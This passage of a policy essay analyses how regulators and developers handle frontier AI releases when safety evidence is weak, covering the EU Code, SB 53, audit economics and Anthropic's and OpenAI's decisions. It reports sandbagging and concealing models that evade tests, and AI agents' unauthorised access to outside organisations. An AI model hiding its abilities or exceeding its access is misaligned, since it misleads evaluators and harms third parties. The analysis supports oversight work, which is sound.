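The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed or that was on the market before the Code. It applies only if the developer foresees no materially different route to harm and knows of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't matter for the risk. A sandbagging model could meet this last condition, so the exception is only as reliable as the developer's checks for sandbagging.

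The second exception covers a developer that looked for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to "take into account the potential additional uncertainty" when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This exception doesn't cover a developer that finds evaluators but gives them too little access, information, time or resources, because the Code separately requires developers to provide enough of each. The exception also doesn't mention cost or a tight release date. In its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, a developer has to describe the access it gave outside evaluators or justify not using any.

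### The safety margin

Even when outsiders have tested a model, the developer must include a safety margin in its judgement that the risk is acceptable. The margin has to be "appropriate" and allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The risk may grow after the assessment, for example because the model's abilities improve.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the tests failed to bring out the model's full ability.
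- The safeguards may fail, for example because users get around them.

The Code gives no formula for how much margin to add for uncertainty. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it could score 60% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems, and the model scores 48%. The developer adds 5 points for later improvements and 5 because weak prompting may have lowered the score. That brings the total to 58%, so the risk is acceptable without the stronger safeguards. If the developer adds another 5 points because no outsider has tested the model, the total is 63% and the model needs them.

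Under the Code, a developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting who can use the model, or keeping it off the market, and then reassess the risk. The Code therefore links missing evidence to restrictions more directly than most safety policies do.

The weakness is that the developer chooses both the threshold and the margin, so it could "take into account" the missing evaluation and conclude that nothing needs to change. The AI Office could check whether the margin has changed by asking which results the developer would have accepted with an outside evaluation but would not accept without one.

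The Code also covers some of the other gaps described earlier. Developers must tell the AI Office about changes that affect how well safeguards work, and the Code gives the example of a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. They must state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold, and update the report if one occurs. If they lack some required information about a serious incident, they must say so in the incident report.

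### Three readings of "appropriate" access

The Code requires evaluators to have "adequate" access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients and written reasoning. Under its glossary, something can be appropriate through "best practices", "the state of the art" or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues turn these into three access levels (AL), which describe what an evaluator receives, whereas the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how confident an auditor is.

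| Level | Standard in the Code | What the evaluator gets | When it might suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Black-box access, including written reasoning and versions without safety training or filters; basic information; at least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | State of the art | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities, filter responses and details of the company's own tests | A significant jump in abilities |
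| AL3 | More innovative | Also activations, gradients, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | A step change in abilities, a release decision that depends on the results, or tools that make white-box access safe |

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. Even AL1 would improve on the week or so that outside evaluators had with some Claude models, since under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

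The levels are an interpretation of the Code, and the paper acknowledges that people can read it differently. It also warns that following best practice or the state of the art is not necessarily enough to comply. One passage in the Code suggests that AL1 is too low for most new models. It requires evaluations to use at least state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's abilities and for limiting deception such as sandbagging, and it lists fine-tuning among those methods. Outside evaluators have to meet the same standard, which is hard if they can't fine-tune the model. The sandbagging game described earlier also supports a higher level, because fine-tuning exposed the best-hidden model. AL2 seems the better minimum for any claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

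### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission can have a model evaluated without relying on evaluators that the developer chose. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office can demand information under Article 91 of the AI Act, and it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or the Act's scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk. The Commission's *Article 92* page adds that the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

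A company that ignores a request for information, gives incomplete or misleading answers, or refuses access to a model can be fined. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Act mentions access through a programming interface and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more detailed. The Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company cannot learn which tests they ran. The access must suit the purpose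 of the evaluation, and the Commission has to specify what it wants and by when.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and there are initial grounds for finding that the company broke the law. Weak evidence of safety would therefore not be enough on its own. A company's refusal to provide evidence might help establish a breach, but the regulation doesn't address that case.

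The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that this was the first use of the powers but did not name the companies.

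In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

By mid-October, the Commission had confirmed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies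 to the incidents.

The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). None of these accounts mentions an evaluation under Article 92, a fine or a ban. The Commission has used its power to demand evidence, but apparently not its power to collect it directly.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, rely mainly on disclosure. Their main duties apply to large frontier developers. California defines these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York law, which was amended to be close to California's, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

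| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A summary of the developer's safety framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its catastrophic risk assessment | Similar to California |
| What the authorities get | The full model report | Reports of critical incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Reports of incidents within 72 hours |
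| What the developer may redact | From the public version, details that would weaken safeguards and sensitive commercial information; from the AI Office's copy, only what national security law requires | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar to California |
| Must an outsider check the model? | Yes, with two exceptions | No | No |

California requires a developer to disclose the extent to which it involved outside evaluators. A developer that involved none can lawfully say so, and it doesn't have to widen a safety margin or restrict the model as a result. Readers learn that the evidence is missing, but they must decide for themselves what follows from that.

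California's SB 53 has a useful rule on redactions. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full version for five years. This is close to what METR negotiated with Anthropic. But SB 53 doesn't require the developer to state whether its conclusions depend on the redacted material, which is what a reader most needs to know.

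SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives developers some legal reason to claim no more than their evidence supports. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for companies this large, so bad publicity may deter them more.

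### The US government's framework

*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the federal government has a framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under freedom of information law and sued to get them. In September 2026 the government handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out.

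The pages show that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions, but almost nothing else. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case expected to agree soon on a timetable for further releases.

The released records don't show what evidence a developer has to supply, whether it can refuse, or what happens to a model if the evidence is weak. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, but that doesn't justify hiding the criteria. Without the criteria, outsiders can't check whether the government holds every company to the same standard, and they can't treat its approval of a model as evidence that the model is safe.

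### Where the rules assume more access than evaluators have

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't rule out hidden aims. As part of that argument, they reviewed 21 laws, codes and policies, comparing the access that each one's evidence seems to require with the access that evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute routinely received in 2024 and 2025.

| Rating | Meaning | Number | Examples |
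|---|---|---|---|
| Green/amber | Evaluators can already check some of the claims | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify |
| Amber | Evaluators could close the gap with better access arrangements | 16 | The EU Code; the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk; South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Red | Independent evaluators do not currently have the access needed | 3 | The AI Act's rules on human oversight and conformity checks; SB 53; California's vetoed SB 1047 |
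| Not rated | | 1 | A United Nations resolution |

The AI Act's rule on human oversight is an example of a red rating. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but the Act doesn't specify how accurate the interpretation has to be or how anyone should check it. A company could appear to comply by supplying a chart of which words the model attended to, even if the chart revealed little about how the model reached its answer. Singapore did best because its toolkit mostly tests properties that can be seen in a model's outputs, such as bias and robustness.

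The authors acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Some ratings are open to challenge. The authors list the EU Code as requiring only behavioural evidence, although the Code names activations and gradients. They also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties.

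Seth and Sankarapu's red rating for SB 53 is their most debatable. By their own account, the law accepts a developer's tests and documents as evidence, and evaluators can already examine both. They rate it red because such evidence can't prove that a model has no hidden objectives. But SB 53 requires developers to assess and report catastrophic risks, not to prove that none exist. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that many rules deliberately regulate a company's process rather than the result. In those cases, the danger is that readers will assume a report has been verified because it complies with the law.

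The inventory also predates the European Commission's July regulation. The Commission can now demand far more access than independent evaluators usually get, so its main limit may be a shortage of skilled staff and reliable methods. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and warned that nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI development.

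## Should a model be released when the evidence is weak?

The published laws and codes mostly leave the release decision to the developer, who often has to make it before anyone can show whether the model is safe. Releasing the model to everyone and shelving it are only two of the options. For the invented chat service described earlier, the full range might look like this:

| Option | What happens | Main drawback |
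|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can use the model | If the model is unsafe, nothing limits the harm |
| Release with stronger safeguards | Anyone can use it, but filters block more questions about biology | The filters block some legitimate questions and may miss dangerous ones |
| Restricted or staged release | Approved laboratories use it first, and others join as results come in | Most users wait, and the first users may not resemble the later ones |
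| Delay | Nobody uses it until outside biologists have tested it | Everyone waits, and the results may still be unclear |
| No release | The company shelves the model | The public gets no benefit, though staff may still use the model internally |

Weak evidence is a stronger objection to publishing a model's weights than to selling access over the internet, because a company can tighten restrictions on access later but can't recall weights that it has published for anyone to copy.

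### An expected-loss calculation

In the earlier discount example, a model that passed black-box tests still had a 3.9% chance of being unsafe, because some unsafe models conceal their faults. If the tests had been able to detect concealed faults, the chance would have been 1.1%.

Suppose that full release brings a gain of 2, and also a loss of 100 if the model is unsafe. Restricted release brings a gain of 0.8 and a loss of 10 if the model is unsafe. Shelving the model is worth 0. These figures are invented, but the units could be hundreds of millions of dollars. If *r* is the chance that the model is unsafe, then

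value of full release = 2 − 100*r*

value of restricted release = 0.8 − 10*r*

At a 3.9% risk, full release is worth −1.9 and restricted release is worth 0.4, so the company should restrict the model. At 1.1%, full release is worth 0.9 and restricted release is worth 0.7, so the company should release it fully. With these gains and losses, full release is best when the risk is below about 1.3%, restricted release is best between 1.3% and 8%, and not releasing the model is best above 8%.

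An evaluator who can defend only a range of assumptions may not be able to choose among the three answers. The ranges used earlier gave a risk between 1% and 14%, which covers all three. A company in that position can still use the calculation to see how much the estimate would have to change, with better evidence, to alter the decision.

### What an audit is worth before release

The company could also pay for better evidence before deciding. Suppose an audit would catch 90% of the unsafe models that hid their faults in the first test, but would be no better at finding faults that the first test missed for other reasons.

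Of the original 1,000 models, 937 passed the first test. Of these, 30 were unsafe and concealing, and seven were unsafe models that the test had simply missed. The audit catches 27 of the 30. That leaves 910 models, of which ten are unsafe, so a model has a 97.1% chance of passing the audit and a 1.1% chance of being unsafe if it does. The value of the audit follows in three steps:

1. If the model passes, the company releases it fully, which is worth 0.901. If the model fails, the company shelves it, which is worth 0. The average is 0.971 × 0.901 = 0.875.
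2. Without the audit, the best choice is restricted release, which is worth 0.405.
3. The audit is therefore worth 0.875 − 0.405 = 0.47.

The company should commission the audit if it costs less than 0.47 units, including the cost of any delay. If a unit is $100 million, that limit is $47 million, far more than the minimum of about $1 million that Brundage and colleagues gave for a moderate-assurance audit. But nobody can yet offer an audit that detects concealment this well, and a weaker one would be worth less.

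Delaying release for an audit may cause losses beyond the auditor's fee. Suppose gains and losses build up evenly over the model's useful life. If the company releases nothing during the audit, waiting is better than settling for restricted release when the audit takes less than about 54% of that life. A company that replaces its model every six months could wait a little over three months.

Releasing the model to approved laboratories while the audit runs could work better than waiting for the audit to finish. If the audit takes a quarter of the model's life, this staged release is worth 0.76, compared with 0.66 for waiting and 0.41 for permanent restriction. The advantage would disappear if an unsafe model could do its worst damage on the first day.

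### How the answer changes with the losses

The next table keeps the gains and the 3.9% risk but changes the losses. Restricted release always causes a tenth of the harm of full release.

| Loss if unsafe, full / restricted | Best choice now | Best choice after passing the audit | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 2 | Full release | Full release | 0.52 |
| 100 / 10 | Restricted release | Full release | 0.47 |
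| 300 / 30 | No release | Restricted release | 0.46 |
| 1,000 / 100 | No release | No release | 0 |

In the last row, the audit is worthless because even a pass leaves too much risk to release the model. A developer facing losses that large needs much tighter restrictions or much stronger evidence than another ordinary check would provide.

The first row shows why a company and the public may disagree. If the company expects to bear only a fifth of the harm, perhaps because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest, full release is worth 1.2 to the company but −1.9 when everyone's losses are counted. A company can therefore do the calculation honestly and still release a model that it should have restricted.

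Developers also need evidence that the restrictions work. At a 3.9% risk, restricted release is worthwhile only if limiting access to approved laboratories cuts the loss from 100 to below about 20. Stronger safeguards on a public service might do better. If they lowered the gain from 2 to 1.8, they would beat restricted release as long as they cut the loss to about 35. Two developers roughly followed this approach in 2025, releasing models publicly with stronger safeguards.

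### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls ASL-3, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on important tests, and Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard.

Anthropic's policy at the time placed the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. Anthropic said it had to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

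The new safeguards were narrow. Classifiers checked requests and replies as they appeared and blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were meant to stop long, detailed assistance rather than single facts that anyone could look up. More than 100 security controls protected the weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would slow down anyone trying to steal such a large file. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

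Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, even though OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the threshold for that rating.

The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about virology problems, the model did no better than earlier ones. On ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while its predecessor o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people who have laboratory experience, but they also found that it still gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced user back by months. During some of the outside tests, the product seemed to change and began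 answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, which lowered its scores.

OpenAI was cautious because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each new model improved only slightly, so a company that demanded clear proof of a jump each time could cross the threshold without noticing. OpenAI's Boaz Barak said it would have been "deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations" (Fortune, 2025), even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous. OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating, again without definitive evidence.

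Both decisions seem right, and both were fairly easy. The filters used some computing power and blocked some legitimate questions, but the companies could still sell the models to everyone. Outsiders also could do little to check the safeguards they couldn't test. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent* points out that OpenAI's standard for "High" security is so vague that outsiders basically can't disprove a claim to have met it.

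### A restriction that no rule required

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a small number of partners, who could use it only for defensive cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The evidence of danger was strong, but it was unclear how much harm would follow if everyone had the model.

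Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, though it states in the model's system card that its safety policy did not require this. A company that followed only its written rules could therefore have released the model to everyone. Anthropic also held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely, which it had never done before.

In the system card, Anthropic also acknowledges problems with the rest of the evidence. Mythos Preview scored too high on many of the most objective tests for them to measure its limits, so Anthropic had to rely more on staff impressions and noisy trends in past results. Late in the process, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust the model's written reasoning too much. The company still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but it was less confident about whether Mythos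 Preview could dramatically speed up AI research than it had been about any earlier model.

Restricting the model gave Anthropic time to prepare a wider release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company later developed the Fable models to offer comparable abilities more broadly despite the risk of misuse. This is a good use of restricted release because the company used the delay to change what it could safely offer.

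### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company reaches it when AI contributes substantially to doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for its planned sale of shares, states that the company has met this threshold. Anthropic based this decision on its overall pace of progress and the models it expects to build, not on the performance of its current ones.

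The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows the company to act on a doubling that it observes or expects.

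Acting on a forecast makes sense here because test scores can show that research has sped up only after the research has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in the share-sale documents that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. METR had also judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check the forecast, however. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't specify a date, the expected size of the speed-up or which future models the forecast covers. METR saw forecasts for future models during its assessment, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing them.

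Meeting the threshold also does not oblige Anthropic to stop or restrict anything. The policy's plans include keeping central records of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and finding weaknesses in safeguards more effectively than outside bug hunters do. These would improve the evidence available for later decisions. But a company can easily declare early that a threshold has been met if doing so has little effect on its business, so this decision is weaker evidence of Anthropic's caution than it would have been if a pause had depended on it.

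### The costs of caution

Restricting a model can also do harm. A hospital outside the Mythos Preview programme couldn't use the model to find flaws in its own systems, and a filter may block a biologist's legitimate question. In the calculation, these harms are the difference between a gain of 2 from full release and a gain of 0.8 from restricted release. If the true difference is larger, full release remains the better choice up to a higher level of risk.

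Delaying a release also may not produce the missing evidence. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. A company should therefore ask how long the evidence would take to gather and what result would change its decision, since it has no reason to wait if no plausible result would.

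The argument from competition is more troublesome. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. If a rival already offers an equally dangerous model, releasing another adds less harm. A company that counts only the added harm might estimate the loss at 20 instead of 100 and conclude that full release is fine.

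A developer may argue that releasing its model adds little harm because a rival has released, or will soon release, a similar one. If every developer reasons this way, each release looks nearly harmless while the total risk grows. A company that wants to release its model can also easily underestimate the added harm. The argument is strongest when the rival's model is already public and outsiders have confirmed that it has the same abilities. It is much weaker when it relies on a prediction that someone else will soon release something similar.

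### Thresholds that loosen under pressure

Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is for a company to bind itself. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that language and divided its safety measures into those it would take regardless of what competitors did and those it recommended for the whole industry. Semafor reported that a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

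The same revision raised the next threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, that threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model reached it, the company had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the revision replaced this threshold with two years' progress in one year, which had previously marked the level above. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to produce the affirmative case.

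Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on overall risk, including some risks from models used only inside the company. The pause commitment had also been weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain promises it won't keep, though they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and offer nothing in return.

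According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, since the 2025 safeguards show that a voluntary policy can change what a company does. But those safeguards were affordable, and it is much less clear that a company would keep a voluntary policy if reaching a threshold meant giving up a year's revenue.

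The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable in a young field, and a new version isn't necessarily weaker. But anyone relying on a threshold should check which version applied when the company made its decision.

### Why lenience rewards withholding evidence

A company has little reason to supply evidence if withholding it doesn't affect what the company may do. Suppose a company cares only about its own gains and knows that a regulator will allow full release without an audit. If it skips the audit, it gains 2. If it takes the audit, it has a 97% chance of passing and gaining 2, and it gains nothing if it fails, so its average gain is 1.94 before paying the auditor. The company will therefore skip the audit, even though its model is very likely to pass.

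Now suppose the regulator allows only restricted release without an audit. This gives companies with good models a reason to prove that their models are good. The same company would get a payoff of 0.8 if it skipped the audit, so it will take the audit as long as the audit costs less than 1.14.

A company will still refuse the audit if it privately thinks its model has more than a 60% chance of failing, because the audit would then bring it less on average than the 0.8 it gets from restricted release. The companies that refuse will therefore be mostly those with reason to think their models are unsafe. In this example only unsafe models fail, so a model with a 60% chance of failing has at least a 60% chance of being unsafe. Restricted release of such a model is worth 0.8 − 6 = −5.2 to everyone together.

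The right response therefore depends on why the evidence is missing. If no adequate audit exists, restricted release is reasonable at a 3.9% risk. If a company turns down an audit it could easily have accepted, the risk is probably higher than 3.9%, and the regulator may have to refuse release altogether.

Some refusals to give outside access have good reasons, as the discussion of adverse inference showed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk that such access can create, including theft of the model and evaluators' accounts that stay open after the work ends. Google, which has an obvious interest in the subject, supported the project, but the risks are real. The paper also matches each kind of access with its risks and with ways to reduce them, which a regulator could use to test a refusal.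 For example, the risk of theft may justify refusing to hand over weights, but it is a poor reason to refuse an evaluator who only wants to send the model questions.

Even when outsiders obtain evidence, companies may not visibly act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk about particular models or developers. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had made public and linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of the problems without announcing it, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower. But outsiders asked to trust a company's judgement have little public evidence that it responds to such findings.

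### Automatic tightening or case-by-case judgement

One remedy is to decide in advance what happens when evidence is missing. For the invented chat service, a rule might read:

| Missing evidence | Restriction until someone supplies it |
|---|---|
| No outsider has tried to defeat the filters | Only identity-checked staff of approved laboratories may use the service |
| No independent tester has fine-tuned the model to look for hidden abilities | The company treats the model as having the dangerous ability |
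| Nobody has confirmed that the tested model is still in use | The company returns to the last version that an evaluator confirmed |
| Logs of the company's own AI agents are incomplete | The agents need human approval before acting outside a test environment |

Such a rule removes the reward for withholding evidence, and applying it doesn't require accusing the company of bad faith. It also settles the argument before a release date is close. The EU's Code requires developers to allow a safety margin for uncertainty, but each developer chooses its size, so the margin is easier to shrink than a fixed restriction.

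But automatic rules can backfire. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argued its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The thresholds were also vague enough for Anthropic to avoid such a declaration. It found that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it couldn't tell whether they had crossed them.

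The rule in the table is less exposed to this problem because its triggers are easier to observe. It is much easier to establish whether an independent tester has fine-tuned a model than whether the model could help a novice make a weapon, which people can argue about for months. Modest steps also help, because a company has less reason to dispute a trigger that limits one group of users than one that stops all development.

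A company could still satisfy such a rule with a poor test, for example by hiring a friendly evaluator for two days. The rule therefore has to specify who can run the test, with what access and for how long. It should cover only evidence the safety case depends on. Otherwise a trivial gap would restrict a useful model, and people would soon grant exceptions.

No list of requirements will cover everything. For example, the policy's requirements did not cover Mythos Preview's main danger, and Anthropic restricted the model because people at the company judged that they should. Case-by-case judgement is also better at weighing unusual benefits, such as a model's ability to find flaws in hospital software before criminals do.

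It is probably best to let companies use their judgement to tighten restrictions at any time, but make it harder for them to use judgement to loosen restrictions. If the evidence is still missing, a company that wants an exception should have to publish its reasons and get approval from people who aren't responsible for sales. Anthropic's policy has a version of this rule, which requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if the company proceeds partly because its model adds little to the risk that competitors already create. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect a majority of its board.

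The company can still rewrite the rule. A regulator, or a large customer with a contract, can hold the company to the version it agreed to. This outside enforcement matters most for expensive restrictions, which a company under pressure will be most tempted to remove.

A rule should also state which result would lift each restriction. Anthropic, for example, said in advance that it might lift the ASL-3 safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them, which gave it a reason to keep testing. Time without an incident should not be enough, since a restricted model has had fewer chances to cause one.
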